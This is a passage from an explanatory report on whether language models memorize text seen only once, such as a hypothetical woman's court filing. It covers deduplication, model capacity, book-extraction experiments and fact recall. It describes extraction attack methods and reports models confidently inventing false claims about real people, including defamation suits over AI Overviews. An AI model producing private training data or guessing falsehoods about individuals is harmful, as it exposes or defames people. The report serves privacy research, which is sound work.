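| 1 random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between every 20 | 0.70 |
| Reworded by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The first two rows give the range across models, and the others come from GPT-Neo 1.3B alone. By this measure, two copies of Averill's fourth paragraph, each with a tenth of its tokens changed, would increase the paragraph's memorization more than one additional exact copy would.

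A reworded version counts for less, even though it keeps the meaning. The rewordings that shared the most wording with the original had the highest value, 0.34, and copies with a fifth of their tokens replaced at random had the same value. So a newspaper that quotes Averill contributes more to memorization of the filing's wording than one that retells her story. A retelling could still teach a model about her epilepsy.

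These results come from models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning. They also found that altered copies contributed to extraction much as they did to membership detection.

An earlier experiment shows how altered copies can get past an exact-match filter. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books that contained 100-token canaries. Their membership attack reached an AUC of 0.59 with one copy of a canary, 0.90 with ten exact copies, and 0.87 with ten versions that each had four tokens replaced. If the four changes are evenly spaced, no unchanged stretch reaches 50 tokens, so the standard filter is very unlikely to remove any of the versions.

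Altered copies are common in real corpora too. In the Pile, almost 30 percent of the repeated sequences had at least one other version that differed by at most four tokens. For their 2026 study, the researchers picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each from SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. On average, these sequences had about 4,000 more versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. The researchers estimated that removing every repeated 50-token passage would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits.

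Averill's filing is unlikely to have thousands of altered copies. The researchers chose sequences that were already very common, and they do not expect an arbitrary sequence to have many altered copies. Their counts show that deduplicated corpora still contain a lot of repetition, but not how many apparently unique documents have one or two altered copies.

### How recent open corpora are deduplicated

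Deduplication rules differ between corpora, and small differences determine which copies remain. SlimPajama's developers removed documents whose similarity to another document, measured with runs of 13 words, was above 0.8, which cut the data by almost half. The developers of RefinedWeb, another web corpus, removed near-duplicate documents and then repeated passages of 50 tokens. The original Dolma, a predecessor of the corpus behind OLMo 3, was deduplicated by exact matching of documents and paragraphs.

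*The Common Pile v0.1* describes comparing documents across all its sources, so a copy in one archive can match a copy in another. Two documents count as duplicates if they share more than 90 percent of their 20-word runs. A single changed word alters 20 overlapping runs, so a few errors can put a near-copy below the threshold. Averill's filing has 721 of these runs. A copy with three scattered errors still shares 92 percent of them and counts as a duplicate, but a copy with four shares only 89 percent and stays in the corpus. Under SlimPajama's rule, a copy would need about seven scattered errors to stay in.

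RealNews is an older collection of news stories whose developers checked for duplicates by comparing only the first 100 characters of each document. A second copy of a story therefore stayed in if it began with a different place name. Lee and colleagues later found that nearly 14 percent of the documents in RealNews were near-duplicates.

### Redundancy and frequency

Redundancy measures how much of a text a reader could lose and still recover the meaning, so it depends on the text itself, not on how many copies the corpus contains. Averill's demand for a jury trial is highly redundant because a lawyer could fill in most missing words, but her street address has little redundancy because nobody could guess a missing house number.

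In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied whether redundancy is linked to memorization in the Pythia models. They tested about 10,000 passages from the Pile and counted a passage as memorized if the model's output contained more than half of the two-token sequences in the true continuation. About 79 percent of the memorized passages had low redundancy. When the researchers inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the prompts, scores for memorized passages fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passages with low redundancy were about twice as sensitive to these changes as the rest.

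The 79 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other passages also had low redundancy. If 79 percent of them did, redundancy would make no difference. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion in the study's abstract that more redundant content is easier to memorize. And a passage with low redundancy can have many copies, as a widely quoted serial number would, so the result does not show that a model is likely to memorize an unusual passage from a single copy. The sensitivity to altered prompts suggests that someone who remembers Averill's filing imperfectly would be less likely to extract it than someone who can type its opening exactly.

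### What deduplication does for a true singleton

If Averill's filing had five copies and deduplication removes four, her risk falls because the filing has become a singleton. If it was already a singleton, deduplication has no copy to remove but shrinks the rest of the corpus, so the filing's share of the data rises. Removing repeated 50-token passages cut C4 by about 7 percent, which would raise the filing's share by about 8 percent. SlimPajama's reduction by almost half would nearly double the share, although a 1,000-token filing would still make up less than two billionths of that corpus.

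The filing's larger share of the corpus leads to more exposures only if the developer makes more passes. A developer who makes one pass over the smaller corpus still trains on the filing once, though with fewer later updates to overwrite it. But if the developer trains on a fixed number of tokens and the corpus shrinks by half, one pass becomes two, and the model trains on the filing twice. If the threefold increase that Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel measured applied here, the model would produce text from the filing about three times as often, starting from a very low rate.

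Exact-match deduplication can also delete the stock clauses that the filing shares with other complaints, but it leaves the paragraphs specific to Averill, including the one about her seizure. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to remove sensitive data such as medical records, which they say should never be in training data.

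## How model size and corpus size change the risk

Developers usually train larger models on larger corpora, and the two changes have opposite effects on the risk that a document seen only once can be extracted. Extra parameters let a model store more of its training data, while extra text leaves less capacity for each document. Ruth Averill's risk depends on the balance between the two, and on whether a model uses any of its extra capacity for text it saw only once.

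### Larger models in the same family

The fairest test of size compares models that share a design and training data and differ only in number of parameters. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues compared the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters. On a sample with many heavily duplicated passages, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages that the model completed exactly by 19 percentage points. Size made no such difference among the GPT-2 models used for comparison, so better guessing alone does not explain the increase.

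Model size mattered much less for passages drawn at random from the Pile. The largest model was almost 50 times as large as the smallest, but its extraction rate was only three percentage points higher. Much of the effect of model size therefore seems to come from text with many copies.

Data preparation can also matter more than model size. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlapped with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. The researchers could not tell whether careful curation or small differences in the data explained this.

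Hayes and colleagues repeated the comparison with probabilistic extraction, using 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence that is part of the Pile. With greedy decoding, Pythia 1B completed 0.76 percent of the passages, Pythia 2.8B 1.3 percent and Pythia 12B 3.07 percent. With top-k sampling and as many attempts as needed, the rate could reach 9.04 percent for the 2.8B model and 16.07 percent for the 12B model. The standard greedy test therefore understated the rate by more percentage points in the larger model. As a check, the researchers ran Pythia 2.8B on emails it had not trained on, and it reproduced fewer than 1 percent of them even with very many attempts.

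These are real people's emails, which makes them a closer parallel to Averill's filing than software licences are. But replies and forwarded messages often quote earlier ones, so many of the passages probably had several copies.

Only an experiment that controls the number of copies can separate the effect of model size from that of repetition. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports one with 500 book passages at each copy count. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, from the start of the context window, where recall was best. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 passages. The 1-billion-parameter model's longest exact match was 7,000 tokens, for a single passage. Below eight exposures, no model reproduced even 50 tokens. Across these model sizes, extra parameters greatly increased memorization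 of repeated text but had no visible effect on text seen once. With no successes in 500 passages, the true rate for one exposure could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They ran 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They scored each book with the sliding window described earlier. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that a model would produce at least once in every 100 attempts on average.

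| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |

All three models had trained on Books3. The extraction rate for *Harry Potter* differed greatly between the smallest and largest models. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole book from the six tokens of "Mr. and Mrs. D". *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports the near-verbatim extraction of four whole famous books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a deployed commercial model. But the rate for *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4 percent in all three models. Most of the 200 books gave similar results, with little extractable text beyond the copyright notice. Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was about 0.6 percent.

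Tests with short prompts can miss some memorization. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. A strict probability threshold can miss more. But coverage of *Killer Instinct* stayed near zero even under the far lower thresholds of the matched comparison. Under those thresholds, Cooper and colleagues counted 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* as memorized.

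Parameter count does not explain all of the variation between models. Llama 3.1 70B is only slightly larger than Llama 1 65B but reproduced far more of *Harry Potter*. At a probability threshold of 1 in 1,000, its coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent, compared with 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Within each size class, newer Llama models generally memorized more from specific books than older models did. One plausible reason is that a larger web corpus contains more copies and quotations of a famous book. A larger corpus does not increase memorization of a document that appears only once in this way, because it adds only other text.

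Quotations alone can make part of a book extractable. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of Coates's book it reproduced were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online.

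*Harry Potter* is therefore a poor guide to what a model would retain of Averill's filing, because the book's text appeared in training an unknown but surely large number of times, and the filing appeared once. *Sandman Slim* is a better comparison, but it probably still overstates what a model would retain, since a published novel has reviews, excerpts and perhaps other pirated copies online.

### Measuring how much a model can store

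The book results show what particular models memorized, but not how much a model of a given size could hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this storage capacity with random data:

1. Generate sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token then carries 11 bits of information, and each sequence carries 704.
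2. Train a small model on the sequences for a million steps.
3. Add up the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual tokens. The sum is the number of bits that someone who has the model would still need to write down the data.
4. Subtract this sum from the original number of bits. The difference is what the model has stored.
5. Repeat with larger and larger data sets until the stored amount stops rising. The maximum is the model's capacity.

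Random tokens give a clean measure of memorization. They contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

The researchers trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and the maximum amount of data a model could store rose almost in proportion to its size. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Overall, the estimated capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised capacity by only about 9 percent.

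The exact number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about 2, which other researchers obtained by a different method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 from a similar experiment with random labels and its own small models, where capacity again rose roughly in proportion to model size.

These figures also describe what a model can store after many repetitions. A million training steps of 2,048 sequences each make about 250 passes over a data set of 8 million sequences. On a data set of that size, one model had stored only about 55 percent as much as it did from smaller data sets, and Morris and colleagues expected it to store more with further training. If part of a model's capacity can remain unused after hundreds of exposures, the model may store much less than its capacity after a single exposure.

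### Two bits for a filing

Dividing a model's capacity by the length of its corpus gives the average space available for each token. If c is the capacity per parameter, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the corpus, then

average bits per token = c · P / D

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If that capacity were spread evenly over the corpus, each token would get about 0.002 bits, and Averill's 1,000-token filing would get about 2 bits.

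Two bits would make the whole filing only about four times as probable as it would be for a model that never trained on it. In the earlier hypothetical example, raising the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from one fifth to one half took 66 bits, and the passage was still far too improbable to extract by sampling. Storing the whole filing so that the model could recite it would take about 2,300 bits, if a model that never trained on it would assign each token a probability of one fifth.

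Doubling both the parameters and the corpus leaves the average unchanged, so the number of training tokens per parameter is what matters:

| Parameters and training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Average bits for a 1,000-token filing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2 |
| 70 billion, 15 trillion | 214 | 17 |
| 1.2 trillion, 15 trillion | 12.5 | 290 |
| 8 billion, 500 billion | 62.5 | 58 |
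| 8 billion, 100 billion | 12.5 | 290 |

The last two rows match the results from the larger Hubble models, which memorized less at a given copy count when trained on the larger corpus. The table assumes that a result from models with at most 20 million parameters holds for models tens of thousands of times larger, which nobody has shown.

Even so, the averages are probably too high for real text. A model also has to learn grammar, facts and style, which help it predict many documents at once. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, memorization rose with the size of the data set until the data exceeded the model's capacity, then fell as the model learned general patterns instead of details of individual texts.

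The researchers also tested extraction on this text after removing every duplicate. With 32-token prefixes, models trained on very small data sets could complete every training sequence. As the data set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate on 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. They concluded that all the remaining successes came from general predictability.

### Why an unusual text can take more than its share

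Under the assumptions of Morris and colleagues' proof, the total amount a model memorizes about individual texts cannot exceed its capacity. But this sets no useful limit on any one text. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example could store about 12 million filings in full if it stored nothing else. These would make up less than a thousandth of its corpus, but the capacity limit does not rule out Averill's filing being one of them.

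Models divide their capacity unevenly. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on 65,536 short sequences of mostly English web text, more than it could fully store. Among the sequences the model memorized to some degree, those with the rarest words tended to be memorized most. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The sequence with the rarest words was a Japanese advertisement for a hostel, which the model could reproduce in full from a single token. Duplication can't explain this, because the researchers had removed all duplicates.

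One reason may be that general knowledge helps little with such a text. A model trained almost entirely on English can improve its predictions of a Japanese sentence only by learning that sentence, whereas learning from other complaints also improves its predictions of Averill's. Similarly, in the counterfactual memorization experiments described earlier, unusual documents had high scores and formulaic ones had low scores.

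However, the model saw the hostel advertisement many times. If it was trained on the same schedule as for the random sequences, it made about 31,000 passes over this small data set. It also had about five parameters for every training token, while the 8-billion-parameter model has one parameter for every 1,875 tokens. The experiment shows which texts a model memorises most readily when it sees them repeatedly and has ample capacity, but not whether an unusual text has the same advantage after one pass over trillions of tokens.

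Averill's filing is also much less unusual than a Japanese advertisement in an English corpus. Its words are ordinary, and only the combination of her name, her address and the seizure is rare. A model could store more than the average two bits for those details, but it would have to store far more than that to make them extractable.

### Above 30 billion parameters, and other designs

*Apertus* (2025) tested single exposures in a much larger model. It describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, between 1 and 128 times. They compared the models' output with the next 500 tokens of each passage, using a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

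With greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.178 on passages it had not trained on, 0.184 on passages inserted once and 0.188 on passages inserted 128 times. None of these differs meaningfully from the score for unrelated text. An average could hide one or two recited passages, but the developers also checked individual results. Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all 22 came from works that occur many times in the rest of the corpus, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution.

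This result doesn't show what an ordinary model of that size would do, because the developers trained Apertus with Goldfish loss, a method designed to prevent memorization. Goldfish loss leaves some of a passage's tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model is not trained to predict them there. Even 128 exposures had almost no effect, which suggests that the method worked. It would also have suppressed any effect of one exposure.

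Models with other designs may memorize differently. T5, an older family of models, learned to fill in words deleted from a text instead of predicting what comes next. Carlini and colleagues found that T5's 3-billion-parameter version perfectly restored 3.5 percent of texts that appeared 100 times in its training data, while GPT-Neo 2.7B completed 53.6 percent. The tests and training corpora also differed, so the design may not account for the whole gap.

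Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often more than one at a time. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) prompted diffusion models and ordinary models in the same way to see whether they would complete personal details such as email addresses. The diffusion models leaked substantially less memorized personal information. They reproduced training text more often when they used more steps, because each newly filled blank gives the model more context for the next. Luo and colleagues did not test text seen only once in training.

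Many of the largest current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of weights. A single document therefore directly updates only some of these groups. The model could store less of the document because fewer weights take part, or retain more of it because later documents that use other groups overwrite less. The insertion experiments described so far and Morris and colleagues all used models without this design, so it is also unclear whether 3.6 bits per parameter would apply to all of the weights or only to those that a document uses.

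### How far the controlled evidence reaches

Apart from Apertus, the controlled experiments on single exposures discussed so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Those that trained models from scratch used 83 to 500 billion tokens. Many developers of leading commercial models do not publish model sizes, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2022 that the largest models were already more than 200 times the size of their 6-billion-parameter model. That is over 1.2 trillion parameters, more than 150 times as many as the largest model in these experiments. The 15-trillion-token corpus in the capacity example is 30 times as large as the largest corpus in these experiments.

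*Position* (2025), which argues that researchers pay too much attention to verbatim memorization, claims that huge corpora, large batches and few epochs dilute memorization, and that text seen fewer than four times poses no significant risk. The experiments with small models broadly support the first claim, but they do not establish the second, because they do not cover the largest models. The paper also cites Huang and colleagues for the claim that models memorize less as they get better at language. But in the insertion experiments described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that models that had already trained for longer memorized longer stretches of text.

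Larger models are usually trained on larger corpora, and the two differences partly offset each other. By the capacity formula, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same average capacity per document as the Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The larger model may still learn more from one exposure. In the experiments with book passages, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models first reproduced 50 tokens exactly after 16 exposures, and the 8-billion-parameter model after eight. If the number of exposures needed kept halving with every eightfold increase in model size, it would reach one at about 4 trillion parameters. This estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because the first exact reproductions involved only a few passages and the corpus stayed the same size, but it shows why results from 8-billion-parameter models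 cannot rule out verbatim recall after one exposure in the largest models.

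## Whether a model can state a fact it met once

A model that cannot recite Ruth Averill's filing might still disclose her epilepsy, because a fact takes much less storage than a text. By the earlier estimate, a model would need about 2,300 bits to recite the whole filing, but only about 10 bits to pick out one diagnosis from 1,000 equally common ones. Those 10 bits are still five times the filing's average share in the 8-billion-parameter example. Even if the model does store the diagnosis, this does harm only if a question about Averill brings it out.

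### How researchers test fact recall

Unlike the standard extraction test, a fact test checks only a short answer, and the prompt need not resemble the training text. A tester might ask the model why Ruth Averill lost her job, or measure the probability it assigns to "an epileptic seizure" after "Ruth Averill's employer dismissed her because of". A multiple-choice test would have the model pick the reason from a list.

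These formats can give different results for the same fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the ability to recall a fact and the ability to recognize it emerge at different points in training. It also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". A model that can say why Averill lost her job might therefore be unable to name the worker whom Harlan Castings dismissed after a seizure.

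Short answers are also much easier to guess than 50-token passages, so a test of whether a model learned a fact needs a comparison with similar people who are not in the training data.

### Feldman's argument for memorizing rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a theoretical reason to expect models to memorize things they saw once. His argument concerns classification, where a model assigns a label such as "bird" to each example:

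1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed from different angles. A few are common and very many are rare, which gives the data a long tail.
2. The learning algorithm does not know the frequencies in advance, and it often cannot label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example.
3. Among n training examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n, so they will probably turn up again in new data. Others are outliers that will almost never recur.
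4. A single example does not reveal which kind it is.
5. Subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n together make up a substantial part of new data. To get those right, the algorithm has to memorize the labels of the outliers too.

Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the model mislabels)

where a singleton is an example whose subpopulation appears once. If α is the frequency of a subpopulation,

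τ₁ = E[α² · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

This is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. Mislabeling that one example therefore lowers a model's expected accuracy by the share of new data that the subpopulation is expected to make up.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. The frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that doesn't memorize singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15 percent.

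The theorem describes what the most accurate algorithm would do, which may be very different from what a language model does after one pass over its data. It also assumes that a memorized example helps with later ones. Memorizing Averill's diagnosis makes a model more accurate only if new text mentions it again, although this can't be ruled out during training. The theorem is about memorizing labels, which are much shorter than paragraphs, so it gives no reason to expect verbatim recall.

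Researchers have found support for the theory in image classification, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) presents the first test of it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to cases where a model must combine several rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical data sets.

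### The singleton rate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also start from things that appear once, but they derive a minimum rate of false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. The singleton rate is the number of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of statements of arbitrary facts in that data.

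Suppose a corpus contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20/100, or 20 percent. (The denominator counts statements, not people. If the corpus covered 100 people, with 20 birthdays stated once and 80 stated five times each, the rate would be 20/420, or about 5 percent.)

If the 100 statements arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last. The last one gave a new birthday only if it was one of the 20 whose birthdays appeared once, which had a 20 percent chance. The chance that a 101st statement would concern someone new is therefore also about 20 percent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

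A model straight out of pretraining imitates the distribution of its training text, so about a fifth of the birthdays it states should belong to people it has no information about. It can only guess these, and 364 of 365 guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from the true frequencies at one particular threshold. For 100 statements, the third term is about 6.3, so the formula sets no minimum error rate. For 100 million statements with the same singleton rate, the corrections other than δ total 2 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18 percent.

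*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the share of facts seen only once in training changed the rate of false statements as the theory predicts.

The errors in the proof come from people whose birthdays never appeared in training, so a model could memorize all 20 singleton birthdays and still have the same minimum error rate. This is compatible with Feldman's result. Feldman calculates the error added by failing to memorize what appeared once, while Kalai and colleagues calculate the errors that remain even after memorizing all of it. Neither result shows whether a real model would remember Averill's epilepsy from a single exposure.

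### How many exposures a fact needs

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000.

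These counts overstate how often the model saw the fact. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore state the fact only three or four times. But a model can also get some trivia questions right by guessing.

To separate learning from guessing, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did poorly and the difference between them was small, so the original model had learned little from those few documents.

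More recent results for rare facts are mixed. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model learned about 8 percent of the facts that appeared one to ten times in its training data. A fact counted as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so this figure too may include lucky guesses. The figure also does not separate facts seen once from those seen ten times.

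Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the number of exposures directly. They invented 20,000 people and mixed between 1 and 256 short biographies of each person into web text. Every biography of a person stated the same six facts, including a birth date and an employer, in varying sentences. They trained a model with about 40 million parameters on the mixture, prompted it with the start of a training sentence and checked the first token of the answer. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

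Recall also depends on the training method. Lu and Zhang simulated training with 4-bit numbers, which developers use to save computation. The model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary text was only 2 percent higher.

The number of exposures needed also depends on the test and the model. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters that trained on invented facts and then answered multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

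Prior knowledge of a person may also help a model state a fact about them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models that continued pretraining on documents with updated facts learned little or nothing about entities that had been rare in their earlier training, and any gains were short-lived. Averill is a private individual, so the model would have no prior knowledge of her.

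### What one exposure adds, and how fast it fades

All these tests count correct answers, so they miss changes too small to make an answer correct. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the probability of the correct answer after every training step. They wrote 120 passages about fictional entities and added them to the training data while continuing to pretrain OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Of these passages, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical form and 40 appeared ten times in different wordings.

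Each passage had 15 test sentences: five taken from the text, five paraphrases and five that required combining several statements. One exposure immediately raised the average probability of the correct answer in all three tests, most for the original sentences and least for the combinations. The first exposure had a larger effect than later ones. The effect was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but it did not grow as a model trained on more data.

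The gain then faded. Chang and colleagues found that the remaining share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of later steps. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained on the same passage ten times midway through pretraining, it lost about a quarter of its peak gain with every tenfold increase in steps. At that rate, the gain would disappear after about 100 billion tokens. The estimate for a checkpoint late in pretraining was about 400 billion.

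Those distances would cover only the last 1 to 3 percent of a 15-trillion-token training run. If Averill's filing came earlier, the model would have lost any gain from it by the end. This is a rough extrapolation, because the researchers followed the forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens and fitted these lines to passages seen ten times. The model they tested was also far smaller than the largest current ones.

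Chang and colleagues propose that a fact has a learnability threshold, a gap between exposures beyond which the model forgets each gain before the next one arrives. A document seen once produces only one gain, which would have to be large enough by itself to change the model's answer.

### One wording or several

A model can memorize a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer. They trained models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

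In the next part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), average accuracy was 9.7 percent when each person had one biography in a fixed wording, and 96.6 percent when each had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by examining the models' internal activations. After training on varied wordings, a model encodes a person's facts almost entirely at the tokens of the person's name, so a question containing the name can retrieve them. After training on a single wording, it spreads the information over the other words of the biography. Someone would then have to supply much of the original text to get the fact out. This fits the weak results for name-only prompts in the Hubble experiments and gives Averill some protection.

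But two other results suggest that the protection could be weaker in a real model. When only some people had biographies in varied wordings, accuracy also improved significantly for people whose biographies had a single wording. And when the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent, even with one wording each. A web corpus contains many accounts of famous people and many questions with answers, so a model could learn from these the general skill of stating facts it has learned, and apply it to Averill. It would still need to have retained her diagnosis, and the models in these experiments had learned the biographies well.

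An imprecise answer could also hurt Averill. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on repeated statements of the same facts. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking, which accepted approximately correct answers, than under strict marking. Under strict marking, "a neurological condition" would be wrong for Averill, but an employer who read it would learn nearly as much as from her exact diagnosis.

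### When the answer is invented

A model may give a specific answer about a person even when it has learned nothing about them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also gave wrong titles for his dissertation, and none got the year right.

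A model could avoid such errors by replying "I don't know", so the minimum error rate applies only to models that keep imitating their training distribution. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for that reply. A developer who trains a model to do well on those benchmarks therefore rewards guessing.

A confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is true. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, multiplied confident factual errors by a factor of 10 to 35. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors from five model families and found only seven borderline cases.

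Suppose a stranger asks why Averill lost her job, and the model answers that she has epilepsy. If a model would give this answer 3 percent of the time after training on the filing and 2 percent of the time without it, the answer multiplies the odds that the filing was in the training data by only 1.5. The answer "41 Coldwater Lane" to a question about her address would be much stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to guess a full address. But the stranger would have to know the true address already to recognize the answer as correct.

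Ruth Averill could be harmed whether or not the model's answer is true. If the model invents a theft and attributes it to court records, a prospective employer may believe it. The answer could also be true of another person with the same name.

Two lawsuits against Google concern false statements of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the complaint of James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain this claim. The allegations are unproven, but a judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Google also failed in July to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative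 Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Inference and web search

A true answer about Averill could also come from the prompt. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites research in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85 percent accuracy. If someone pastes in Averill's posts about losing her driving licence and changing her medication, a model may infer that she has epilepsy even if it never trained on the filing. A tester can check for this by replacing her name in the posts with an invented one. If the model still answers epilepsy, it didn't need to recall anything about her.

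Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question. These chatbots can find the court's page, put its text into the prompt and report the diagnosis accurately, even if the model never trained on the page. If a chatbot states a fact that appears on only one page, it is much more likely to have found the fact by searching than to have recalled it from training. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document with the question made its accuracy depend much less on how often the fact had appeared in training.

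To test recall, a tester has to turn search off, which is easiest with a downloaded model. A link to the court's page suggests that the product found the filing by searching, but someone still has to check that the page supports the answer, as Keene's complaint illustrates. The remedy also differs, because taking down the court's page should eventually stop search products from finding it but does not change a trained model.

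## Whether anyone can tell that a document was in the training data

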